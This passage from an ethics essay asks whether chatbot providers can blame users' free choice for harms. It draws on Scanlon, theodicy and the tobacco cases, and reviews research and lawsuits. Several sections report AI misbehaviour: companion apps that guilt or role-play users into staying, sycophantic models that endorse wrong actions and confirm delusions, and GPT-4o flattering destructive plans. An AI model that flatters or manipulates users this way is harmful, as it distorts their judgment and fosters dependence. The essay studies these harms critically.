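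An appeal to choice can serve several of these purposes at once, because it presents the product as promoting freedom and shifts responsibility to the person who got hurt. But a comforting belief can also be true. If a drunk driver crashes a car with no defects, the manufacturer is right to say that the driver is responsible, even though saying so is convenient. Bandura's theory can explain why employees would accept a bad excuse, but it offers no way to tell which excuses are bad.

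### The free-will defence in theology

Theologians debated a similar excuse long before companies used it. If God is all-powerful and perfectly good, it is hard to see why he allows terrible suffering. According to the free-will defence, God gave people freedom because it is a great good, and he could not do so while also guaranteeing that they would choose well. People are therefore to blame for the suffering they cause.

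The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in *Evil and Omnipotence* (1955) that a person can freely choose well once, so there is no contradiction in someone freely choosing well every time. He concluded that an all-powerful God could have made people who always freely choose well. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga replied in *God, Freedom, and Evil* (1974) that God can create free people but cannot determine what they will freely do. He argued that it is possible that any free people God could have created would have gone wrong at least once.

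Mackie's objection is easier to make against a company, because a critic only has to identify a product that would have left users just as free and harmed fewer of them. OpenAI withdrew its most sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, and its users could still talk about whatever they liked. Plantinga's reply doesn't help the company here, because OpenAI could change its own model without controlling anyone's free choices.

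Other philosophers object to any attempt to justify suffering. D. Z. Phillips, in *The Problem of Evil and the Problem of God* (2004), thought it morally wrong to ask what larger good another person's agony serves, because asking this treats the sufferer as a means to that good. The theologian Terrence Tilley argued in *The Evils of Theodicy* (1991) that such justifications obscure real evils and so help them continue. Nick Trakakis has similarly called them morally insensitive. On this anti-theodicist view, a person who has an explanation ready for someone else's suffering responds less fully to it, even if the explanation is logically valid.

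The worry about a company is that saying "he was free to choose" may end an inquiry that should have gone on to establish what the model wrote and why. Defenders of theodicy answer that believers can accept an explanation for suffering without being indifferent to it, and can still work to relieve it. Likewise, a company can contest a lawsuit while repairing its product. Whether its arguments in court slow the repairs is a factual question that philosophy can't settle.

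The free-will defence of God and a chatbot company's appeal to user choice are alike only in structure. In both, someone who created the conditions for harm points to the value of freedom and to the person who made the final choice. A company has less excuse than God in that it sells its product, earns money from its use and can redesign it quickly. But it has more excuse when it honestly fails to foresee a harm, since it doesn't know everything. Appeals to choice are also most plausible when the person who made the choice is the one who suffered, as in many chatbot cases, whereas anyone using the free-will defence has to explain why a murderer's freedom justifies letting him kill someone else.

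### Whether the tobacco comparison is fair

Defenders of AI companies can object that a chatbot is nothing like a cigarette. Cigarettes damage healthy people who use them as the maker intended, whereas chatbots help people to write, study and understand their medical results, and may leave some lonely or distressed users better off. This difference matters a great deal to whether adults should be able to use the product. It also means that some harm may be unavoidable in providing something valuable, which is hard to claim of cigarettes.

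Makers of useful products have shifted blame in the same way, however. According to *Corporate practices and health*, which mentions the disputes over seat belts and airbags, carmakers long avoided stricter regulation by claiming that the driver was the problem. Drivers did cause many crashes. But seat belts don't make a car less useful, so the usefulness of cars was no argument against fitting seat belts. Cars are a better comparison for chatbots than tobacco is, because the remedy is a safer version of something people have good reason to want.

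OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, also had a legitimate use. *Pills and the damage done* describes how its maker, Purdue, and the Sackler family, who owned the company, blamed the opioid crisis on people's irresponsible use of the drug. One of the Sacklers urged the company to "hammer on the abusers in every way possible". Some people did misuse the drug, but Purdue left out how addictive it was and blamed users' addictive personalities.

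Not every accused industry blames its customers so openly. *How personal responsibility arguments help industries avoid regulation* (Mejia, 2013) describes a comparison of tobacco coverage with news about food and drink companies from 2000 to 2011. The food companies mostly ran social-responsibility campaigns and claimed to be "part of the solution", though they too sometimes said that overeating was a choice. OpenAI has used both approaches, announcing new protections for people in distress while arguing in the Raine case that its product was misused.

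The stronger objection to the comparison is that the tobacco companies hid what they knew. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* explains that US cigarette companies disputed in court that smoking caused disease, while also arguing that smokers had voluntarily accepted its known risks. A lawyer at British American Tobacco called this the "tightrope policy", because no US manufacturer could say that smoking was either bad or good for people.

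Nobody has shown that OpenAI ran a decades-long campaign of deception like the cigarette companies'. It has publicly explained what went wrong with GPT-4o, admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and published estimates of how many users show signs of crisis. The link between chatbots and particular deaths is also much less settled than the link between smoking and lung cancer was by the 1980s, so a chatbot company that disputes causation may have a better case than the cigarette companies did.

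This openness helps OpenAI only with users who could have learned of a danger before it harmed them. OpenAI admitted the risk of long conversations in August 2025, after Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin had died, so neither of them could have accepted that risk on the basis of its warning.

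## The middle view: a user can choose freely and the provider still answer

The middle view treats whether an adult may use a chatbot and who must answer for the result as separate questions. Similarly, a gym may sell an adult a climbing session, but her right to climb does not excuse the gym if she falls because its rope was rotten. The middle view accepts both Mill's defence of an adult's freedom and the critics' point that this freedom does not settle what a company owes its users.

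The distinction is easy to miss because "responsible" has several meanings. In *Health Care and Responsibility*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (2019) lists four: that someone has an obligation, that other people's obligations to him are limited, that he deserves blame, or that he has the authority to decide. Bowen Wan had the authority to decide about her own epilepsy treatment, but it does not follow that she deserves blame for stopping her medication, or that OpenAI owed her nothing better than the advice her parents allege she got.

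In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) distinguishes the conditions for blaming someone from what he calls "substantive responsibility", which concerns how consent and other choices change what people owe one another. Zofia Stemplowska explains in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis* that someone who is substantively responsible for an injury has no valid complaint against others about it.

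### Two accounts of why a choice matters

Scanlon's best-known example comes from *The Significance of Choice*, lectures published in 1988, and he used it again in his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). The officials of a town have to dig up hazardous waste that lies near people's homes, because it would otherwise seep into the water supply. Moving it will release chemicals that can damage the lungs of people who are especially sensitive to them. The officials pick a remote new site, put fences and signs around both sites, carry the waste in covered trucks when few people are about, and warn everyone to stay indoors. Scanlon stipulates that they do all that anyone could reasonably expect. A few people still get hurt:

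- A man somehow misses the mailings, broadcasts and sound trucks, and takes his usual walk.
- A woman hears the warnings but doesn't take them seriously. She sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence to watch.
- A man hears the warnings, forgets them, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by.

The curious woman seems to have less to complain about than the man on his walk. On what Scanlon calls the forfeiture view, this is because she knew of the risk and chose to take it, and so gave up her right to complain. Because the view doesn't depend on whether her choice was foolish, it applies equally to another woman Scanlon imagines, who weighs the danger carefully and decides that, at her age, a day's work on a cherished outdoor project is worth the risk.

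Scanlon prefers the value-of-choice view, which starts from the reasons people have for wanting things to depend on their choices. Someone who orders her own dinner is more likely to get food she likes. A present means more if the giver picked it. Deciding for yourself also marks you as a competent adult. But in the town, a choice is useful only for avoiding harm, because nobody wants the opportunity to breathe poison. A warning is then, like the fence, "just another means through which the likelihood of injury is reduced", as Scanlon writes in a passage of the book that Alex Voorhoeve quotes in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*. On this view, the curious woman cannot complain, because the officials had put her in a good enough position to stay safe.

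The forgetful man was in that position too, and Scanlon thinks he cannot complain either, although he never decided to take the risk. Scanlon concludes that having a choice matters more than making one. Voorhoeve points out that this does not refute the forfeiture view, because its defenders can say that people forfeit complaints through carelessness as well as choice.

Scanlon has a better argument against forfeiture. People know that they sometimes choose badly, even knowingly, so it is reasonable for them to want some protection from their own mistakes. For example, a long-term contract should not bind a 14-year-old who signed it without adult guidance. Some 14-year-olds choose wisely, but so many do not that being able to decide whether to sign protects them poorly. Feinberg would mainly ask how voluntary the choice was, but Scanlon thinks that even when a choice is voluntary, others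 may not have done enough for the person who made it.

### The town example rebuilt for a chatbot

Suppose a 30-year-old woman has read a notice in a chatbot app that its safeguards may weaken in long conversations. After a breakup, she talks to the chatbot for five hours one night, though nobody makes her stay. It agrees with every suspicion she voices about her friends, and by morning she has ended her friendships with all of them.

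We need to ask why the danger was there before we ask about the warning. The town's officials could not leave the waste where it was. Voorhoeve notes that even a defender of forfeiture would presumably let people complain if there was no good reason for the choice to carry the harm. Some wrong answers may be unavoidable in any useful chatbot, but constant agreement is avoidable, since ChatGPT remained useful after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. If the provider could easily have removed the flattery, the woman has a complaint on either view.

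The warning the woman received was weaker than the town's. Townspeople learned where the danger was, when it would come and how to avoid it. She couldn't tell from a notice that safeguards "may weaken" what a weakened safeguard looks like, or that hers had just failed. The notice would have helped her more if it had said that the chatbot tends to agree with people who are upset, and that she should talk to someone she trusts before acting on what it writes.

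The chatbot user also read the notice before she became upset, and made her choices afterwards. Scanlon lists ignorance of the alternatives, lack of time, fear and emotional distress among the things that can lead a person to act against what she more steadily wants. The woman at the fence decided before she had breathed anything in, whereas a chatbot user decides again with each message, after hours of replies that may already have changed how she sees her friends.

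The townspeople could avoid the danger by staying indoors for one day. A user who has someone else to call gives up very little by closing an app, but a lonely person may lose the only conversation she will have that day. OpenAI's quick improvement on its own test of emotional reliance is some evidence that a safer product was feasible, though the test does not measure what the change cost OpenAI or whether users lost anything they had reason to value.

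Scanlon accepts that there is a limit to how much protection people are owed. Stemplowska observes that the officials could have posted a guard around the clock and shown a film about toxic exposure on a loop, but Scanlon does not think they had to. Likewise, a provider need not pay someone to read every conversation, which most users would hate. But the duty changes once the officials can see that someone is inside the fence. Scanlon writes that a person who enters recklessly has already had all the protection against contamination that she was entitled to, but keeps her right to treatment or rescue unless a justified policy removes it. If OpenAI's systems flagged Adam Raine's messages as Arshad reported, the company has to explain what it did after the flags, however good its earlier warnings were.

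| Person in the town | Comparable chatbot user | Forfeiture view | Value-of-choice view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man who missed the warnings | Someone who never learned that safeguards weaken in long conversations | He keeps his complaint | He has a complaint unless the provider did all it reasonably could |
| The curious woman | An adult who understood a specific warning and carried on | She loses her complaint | She loses it only if the warning and the other protections were enough |
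| The man who forgot | An adult who read the warning months ago and no longer thinks of it | He keeps his complaint, unless carelessness forfeits it | He loses it only if the warning and the other protections were enough |

The two views differ most over an adult who understood the warning. On the forfeiture view, a provider could answer her complaint by proving that she knew the risk. On Scanlon's view, the provider would also have to defend the product.

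### What a person who consents has consented to

The forfeiture view draws on an old Latin maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, meaning that a person who consents suffers no wrong. This is plainly right in many cases. A boxer, for example, cannot complain that his opponent hit him. But he consented only to punches from an ordinary glove, not from one with a piece of metal hidden inside.

Consent to use a product therefore isn't consent to everything that may result from using it. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon (2013) describes a climber who signs a gym's waiver, stating that she understands the risks and will not hold the owner liable for injuries, except those due to the gym's negligence. The exception makes sense because someone who accepts a risk assumes, in judging its size, that the other side is taking ordinary care. If the gym stops checking its ropes, she faces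 a larger risk than the one she accepted.

The same goes for chatbot users. People can disagree about whether OpenAI was negligent when it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite some expert testers' doubts. If it was, users had not consented to the negligence, because they had no way of knowing about the doubts.

Consent also has to be clearer when more is at stake. If a gym is closing and warns its members to empty their lockers by a certain date, Scanlon thinks it may give away the shoes of a member who forgot. He also thinks a waiver can bind a man who didn't read it properly because he was trying to impress the woman next to him, as long as he should have understood what he was signing. But this depends on how much the signer stands to lose and how much letting him off would burden others. For very serious losses, Scanlon suggests, only explicit and conscious consent may protect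 people well enough. A notice like the gym's is therefore unlikely to be enough when a chatbot user risks psychosis or death.

### Blame is not a fixed sum

Moral blame does not have to add up to 100%, so blaming the user more does not require blaming the company less, although people often talk as if it did. Under comparative fault, a larger share of the damages for the user does leave a smaller share for the company, because there is one sum of money to divide.

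Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, a short account of their book, distinguish accomplices, who contribute to a wrong that someone else commits, from co-principals, who commit a wrong together. Each co-principal "bears the full responsibility, shared with all co-principals". Bringing a friend along does not halve a burglar's guilt.

An accomplice plays a secondary part, and his blame depends on how close his contribution was to the harm, how reversible it was and how often he made it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, says his blame depends on how bad the wrong was, how responsible he was, how much he contributed and how far he shared the wrongdoer's purpose. The wrongdoer's own blame is not on the list. A man who knowingly supplies the rifle for an assassination may deserve less blame than the gunman, because his part was further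 from the death, but he does not become less guilty if the gunman turns out to be guiltier. Lepora and Goodin argue that he is complicit if he contributes knowingly, even if he does not want the victim dead.

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, hold that contributing to wrongdoing can be wrong in itself and still be the right thing to do, if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. An aid agency that pays off a militia to reach starving people might be an example. Gregory Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, is stricter and thinks that an accomplice's contribution is always blameworthy. If Lepora and Goodin are right, a company could be justified in offering a useful chatbot to hundreds of millions of people, knowing that it will sometimes fail badly, and still have to answer to the people it fails.

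The comparison with accomplices is imperfect because complicity requires a wrong to contribute to, and a user who harms only himself may not have wronged anybody. Complicity applies directly only when a user hurts someone else, who, unlike the user, never agreed to anything. When the user harms himself, the provider's fault has to be its own lack of care towards him. As with complicity, though, both parties can be at fault for the same injury without either's fault reducing the other's.

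A user's conduct can still make a provider less blameworthy in another way. If the user hides his purpose and gets around the safeguards, the provider has less reason to expect harm and so deserves less blame. This would be true even if nobody blamed the user.

### How much protection is good enough

Defenders of user choice can object that "good enough conditions" has no upper limit. After any injury, someone can think of one more warning or safeguard that would have prevented it. If the provider were always at fault for leaving it out, a user's choice would never count in the provider's defence.

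The curious woman went to the site because the warning made her curious, so for her it was worse than no warning. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon replies that officials should judge a warning by what people in general have reason to want, and warnings generally keep people safe. Voorhoeve disagrees, because officials who know how people behave can predict that a certain kind of warning will attract someone like her, even if they can't say who.

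Voorhoeve imagines that the officials have two options. They can warn everybody, in which case one curious woman will ignore the warning and get incurable emphysema. Or they can dig under a cover, so that anyone exposed has nothing worse than a cough for a week. The cover uses up money, so the warnings miss one man, who goes for a walk and gets the cough. On the forfeiture view, the officials should warn everybody, because the man could complain about his cough, whereas the woman could not complain about her emphysema after ignoring a warning. Voorhoeve thinks they should use the cover. He still gives priority to harms that people cannot avoid by choosing well, but a large enough difference in severity can outweigh that priority. A less flattering chatbot is rather like the cover, in that many users lose a little praise they enjoyed and a few avoid a disaster they would have helped cause.

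Stemplowska goes further and disputes Scanlon's comparison of a warning to a vaccine that is 95% effective. Scanlon argues that if nobody can know in advance whom the vaccine will fail, it gives everyone some protection, including those who fall ill. Stemplowska replies that we often do know who will ignore a warning, just as we know which of our friends will text while driving. Assuming that causes from before a person's birth determine everything the person does, she would hold people to the harm they bring on themselves only if they acted with disregard for others, like someone who takes risks because the public health service will pay. Few distressed chatbot users fit that description, so on her account a company could hardly ever say that an injured user had no complaint. Scanlon answered an earlier version of her criticism but conceded that part of his answer was "controversial", as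 Peter Chau (2024) notes in *Commentary on "Responsibility for Health and the Value of Choice"*.

Scanlon's theory does limit protection, though. Whether distress should excuse someone depends partly on what everyone else would lose if it did, and people do not want to supervise each other's choices or have others supervise theirs. Choice also has value apart from safety. An adult whose chatbot refuses to discuss death may lose a conversation that matters to her, and may reasonably feel that the company has classed her as incompetent. The theory therefore requires a provider to protect people but also implies that it can protect them too much.

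Scanlon thinks laws restricting people for their own good are easiest to justify when the possible loss is very serious, choice is an unreliable way to avoid it, the choice expresses little about the person making it, and the mistake is so common that the law insults no particular group. A limit on flattery fits all four conditions well, the last because almost everyone is susceptible to praise. A ban on discussing suicide fits the condition about self-expression much less well, because people's views on death can be central to who they are.

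On this view, an adult has no complaint against the provider if she turns on a flirtatious style that is off by default, the chatbot works as described, and she later decides that she wasted a winter on it. Many harder cases fall between hers and that of the woman who broke with her friends. Scanlon admits that he leaves "favorable conditions" vague and that they will differ from one danger to another, so a court or a company can use his theory to identify what to argue about, but not to settle how favorable the conditions must be.

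### Whether shared blame still burdens the victim

By contrast, critics of corporate blame-shifting worry that once anyone concedes the user was partly responsible, the company's lawyers will focus almost entirely on that, as cigarette companies' lawyers did. Even if a bereaved family wins, they may have to listen to an account of their son's failings.

Part of the reply is that someone can have no complaint about an injury without deserving to suffer it. The woman with the outdoor project did nothing foolish, and Scanlon holds that it is never good in itself for anyone to suffer a loss. People who cannot complain about an injury may still have a claim to help with it. Stemplowska says the curious woman might have a complaint if nobody covered her medical costs, although others in greater need could come first when money is short.

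The value-of-choice view also changes the starting point of an inquiry to the conditions that the provider created. If those conditions were not good enough, the user's decision cannot shift the burden to him, so there is much less reason to examine his character and history. This answers the moral objection better than the practical one, because defence lawyers do not have to follow Scanlon's order of questions. Where the law divides damages by fault, a family receives less if a jury assigns some of the blame to their son.

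A user who has died cannot benefit from a claim to help after the harm. If he had a claim to rescue, the provider could have met it only while he was still writing to the chatbot.

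## How free the user's choice is when the product shapes it

The defence that a user chose freely is weaker if the chatbot's replies changed what he believed or wanted while he was making up his mind, because the provider's own product then helped to make the decision. How often and how strongly this happens is partly a question of fact, and researchers have begun to measure it.

### Manipulation, persuasion and pleasing the user

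In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), the philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". They called it "hidden influence" in *Online Manipulation* (2018). The vulnerability could be loneliness or vanity, for example.

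Persuasion openly gives a person reasons to consider. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she plans to quit her job, and it replies that her savings will last two months and that she has no other offer. She can check both facts and decide how much they matter. If the chatbot instead used her fear of looking timid to push her to quit, without her noticing, that would be manipulation, even if quitting was a good idea.

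Pleasing someone need not be manipulation either. A man who asks for a poem in praise of his dog knows what he is getting. Sycophancy is harder to classify. If he asks whether his business plan is sound, and the chatbot praises it as it would praise any plan, he mistakes a compliment for an assessment. But the definition refers to targeting, and perhaps nobody at the company meant to exploit his vanity, since a model trained on users' approval can learn to flatter them without anyone planning it. The lack of a plan affects how much the company deserves blame, but it matters much less to how voluntary his decision was, because he invests his savings on the same false belief either way.

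In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock object that someone can be "manipulated while being fully personally autonomous". For example, a friend might exaggerate how much he will miss you to get you to a party you would have been glad to attend anyway. They conclude that anyone who says manipulative technology takes away people's autonomy has to show it by empirical testing. This seems right, so calling a chatbot manipulative does not settle whether its users chose freely.

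### Pressure at the moment of leaving

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which lets the chatbot reply before they leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

They then tested how six popular companion apps respond. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and announced that it was leaving, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt about leaving early or role-play in which the character held the user back. The rate was 13.5% for Chai, 26.5% for Character.AI and 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation offers as a wellness product, never used such pressure.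 A companion app can evidently work without these replies, although the audit does not show whether the other companies designed them or they emerged from training.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to an AI companion called Jessie. Each participant then said goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

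| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| A hint that she had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Role-play of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A complaint that she had not had an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| A plea that she existed only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

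The hint multiplied the number of messages many times over but kept people only 82 seconds longer than the friendly goodbye did. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages under every kind of pressure, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to go, and many were being polite to the chatbot. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

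The experimenters told these participants to say goodbye when the time was up, so some may have had no strong wish to leave. Nobody tested how repeated pressure affects a person who uses such an app every night. Still, the participants stayed longer without enjoying it more, so a company can't treat the minutes people spend in an app as proof that they are getting what they want.

A company also cannot rely on complaints to reveal the problem. When 1,137 other people read the replies and judged the fictional firm behind them, the reply with the grabbed arm and the plea both made them much more willing to abandon the app and to say that the firm deserved a lawsuit. The hint, which was the most effective reply, did not detectably increase either response, though readers did rate it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye.

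### Flattery and judgment

Eighty extra seconds in an app matters little unless the chatbot also changes what the user thinks. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this for quarrels between people. They first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

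Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. About two-thirds of the participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read either a flattering or a critical reply. The other 800 discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering or a critical version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Afterwards, those who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the critical one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

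Participants also preferred the flattering replies, rating their quality 9% to 15% higher, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. They trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgment just as much as one they thought a person had written. Those who considered the adviser objective were influenced more.

Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one and did not include a neutral one, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. The preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people feel guiltier than they should have. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the wrong,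 the quarrels were fairly minor, and the researchers measured intentions after one conversation, not later behaviour.

Even so, the live experiment matters for voluntariness because a standing instruction that participants never saw changed how they judged their own behaviour in events that they remembered and the chatbot had not observed. Both groups used the same underlying model and differed only in that instruction.

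### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's users went through an uncontrolled version of this experiment when OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. According to VentureBeat (2025), OpenAI meant the update to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. Users found that the model praised almost any idea, and some reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI conceded that such behaviour could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct.

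According to The Decoder, OpenAI said afterwards that it had given users' thumbs-up ratings too much weight in training and had underestimated how their preferences emerge over time. A thumbs-up records a user's first reaction to an answer, before they know whether the advice was good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI promised to change its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. It also said that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the whole industry had the problem and that fixing it would require more substantial changes in how companies develop and train models.

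The flattery was so crude that users noticed it, mocked it and got it removed within days. This gives some support to the user-choice defence, since a market of competent adults should work that way. But users could object only to what they noticed. The flattering replies in Cheng and colleagues' imagined disputes came from a version of GPT-4o dated November 2024, five months before the update that caused the outcry. That version already told people they were in the right when human readers thought otherwise, and it stayed in service.

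### A month of daily use

Dependence takes longer to study than a change of opinion. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 adults for 28 days. The researchers asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice).

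The differences between the assigned groups were small. At equal amounts of use, people assigned the engaging voice finished 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence than people who typed, and they were slightly less lonely. People assigned personal conversations finished slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. The advantages of voice faded among people who used the chatbot most.

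The engaging voice led people to talk for longer, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If it makes people dependent partly by keeping them talking, comparing people at equal amounts of use leaves out that part of the effect.

In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on both dependence and compulsive use. But participants chose how long to talk, so the effect of heavy use can't be separated from their reasons for it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could account for the slight falls in average loneliness and average socialising over the month.

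Most participants in the trial had never used a companion chatbot, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day. Zane Shamblin's parents say he spent four hours chatting in one night. The trial is decent evidence that a few minutes of ChatGPT a day has little effect on most adults, but weak evidence about whether chatbots harmed the people in the lawsuits.

### Distorted beliefs and borrowed decisions in real conversations

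Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and two other institutions looked for the rarer and more serious cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They used an automated method that protects privacy. They count users as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Under this definition, deferring to a chatbot is disempowering only if it leads to one of those results.

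Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values. The most common severe risk was that the chatbot would distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. This risk appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

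Some conversations showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% to have acted against his own values. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back and said "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret something may never return to report it. But another model rated the conversations and sometimes misclassified them. The rates also describe only one company's chatbot and would differ for others.

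Users usually helped cause the distortion. In the typical case, a user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built a larger theory on the answer. Choosing to ask a question is different from choosing the answer, although a defender of user choice may say that the user got what he came for. The researchers list "am I crazy?" among the phrases people used when seeking validation for beliefs that someone was persecuting them, and a person who asks that may have been hoping for a different answer from the one he got.

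### Three ways a choice can fall short

A choice can be less than voluntary because of a standing condition or a passing state. Standing conditions include childhood and long-term illnesses that impair judgment. Sewell Setzer was 14, for example, a condition that Character.AI did not cause. Passing states include sleeplessness, as in a man who thinks he can drive around the clock but may be fit to decide by the following week.

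In other cases the product helped to produce the state of mind in which the user made his choice. For example, he might believe that his family is plotting against him because a chatbot has agreed with him 40 times, or be unable to bear logging off because it has sent messages pleading with him to stay.

This last kind of failure does the most to weaken an appeal to the user's choice. The provider had a part in a belief its chatbot spent weeks encouraging, whereas it did not cause a user's age or illness and may not have known about it. Similarly, a barman who served a customer eight doubles is in a much weaker position to say that driving home was the customer's own decision than one who turned away a stranger who was already drunk.

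The usual signs of consent also become unreliable. A provider might point out that the user kept coming back, praised the chatbot and insisted that he knew what he was doing. This behaviour is good evidence of consent when the product hasn't affected the user's judgment. But a month of flattery from the chatbot would tend to produce the same behaviour, so the behaviour can't show that the flattery did no harm.

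Training a model not to endorse delusions restricts users very little, since hardly anyone who asks a question wants a false answer. Keeping a 14-year-old off an app or making a distressed adult wait restricts them more.

Critics need an objection in Zane Shamblin's case that does not depend on youth, and this kind of failure also gives them one. Bowen Wan's parents do not allege that their daughter was incapable of making decisions. If their account is true, her choice was less than voluntary mainly because of ChatGPT's advice.

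The three kinds often occur together. In Sharma and colleagues' sample, about one conversation in 300 had signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The more vulnerable users were, the more often their conversations had the potential to disempower them. For example, flattery may be dangerous to someone who has not slept, even if a contented person would dismiss it.

However, a person can choose an influence in advance. A drinker knows roughly what alcohol does and decides for himself to have the first glass. Similarly, an adult who deliberately sets up a companion chatbot, understanding that it will agree with everything, has accepted some of the consequences. A provider can make this argument only if its users knew what the product would do to them. The argument applies far better to a user who turned the flattery on than to one who asked for honest advice and got flattery by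 default.

### How much freedom is left

Defenders of the appeal to choice have good answers to much of this evidence. One is that unhappy people seek out chatbots. People who see a physiotherapist every week have worse backs than people who don't, but that doesn't show that physiotherapy harms backs. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people's loneliness at the start largely predicted their loneliness at the end. Anyone who claims that a chatbot isolated a particular user has to show that the user was less isolated before.

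Defenders can also point out that the average effects are small. Friends, advertisements and novels influence people too, so if a shift of a tenth of a point on a questionnaire made a choice involuntary, almost no choice would be voluntary.

An average can hide severe harm to a few users. If one user in 1,000 went from the bottom of the five-point dependence scale to the top and nobody else changed, the average would rise by 0.004, and a trial with 981 participants would probably miss it. Small average effects therefore count against presuming that ordinary users lack control, but they are weak grounds for dismissing a claim about one person whose transcripts show months of escalation. His family would still have to prove what happened to him, which seems fair.

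The best reply is that many users, looking back, approve of how they use a chatbot. If a user knows how the product works and, on reflection, is glad she spent a year of evenings with it, she has a strong claim that the choice was hers. Some users wanted GPT-4o back after OpenAI withdrew it in 2026, and it would be arrogant to assume that flattery had fooled all of them.

User ratings only weakly support this reply. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave a higher share of thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to the average conversation. They acknowledge that this could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". But ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. Ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they still believed it.

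A user's approval of a chatbot counts for more when the user knows what the chatbot got wrong. A provider that wanted to rely on that approval could ask users again some weeks later, after showing them how a less agreeable version would have answered. An adult who still preferred the more flattering version would have a good case for keeping it.

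## Blaming the user in court

In a lawsuit, the dispute over free choice narrows to whether the user's own act relieves the company of responsibility for a harm it could foresee. On 25 November 2025, OpenAI filed its formal answer to the Raines' suit, arguing that the user's act does.

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. In case a court disagreed, it added that he had misused the product. It blamed his "failure to heed warnings, obtain help, or otherwise exercise reasonable care" and the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress", according to NBC News's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* (2025). It also relied on his mental health history and on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services.

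### Misuse and unauthorised use

OpenAI said that Adam had broken its terms of use, which bar under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for suicide or self-harm or to bypass its safeguards. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, found it amazing that OpenAI would fault Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". According to the Raines, the Model Spec required GPT-4o to refuse self-harm requests and offer crisis resources, but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users to clarify their intent. If so, OpenAI's own instructions made it easier for a teenager to get an answer to a dangerous question by giving a harmless reason for asking it.

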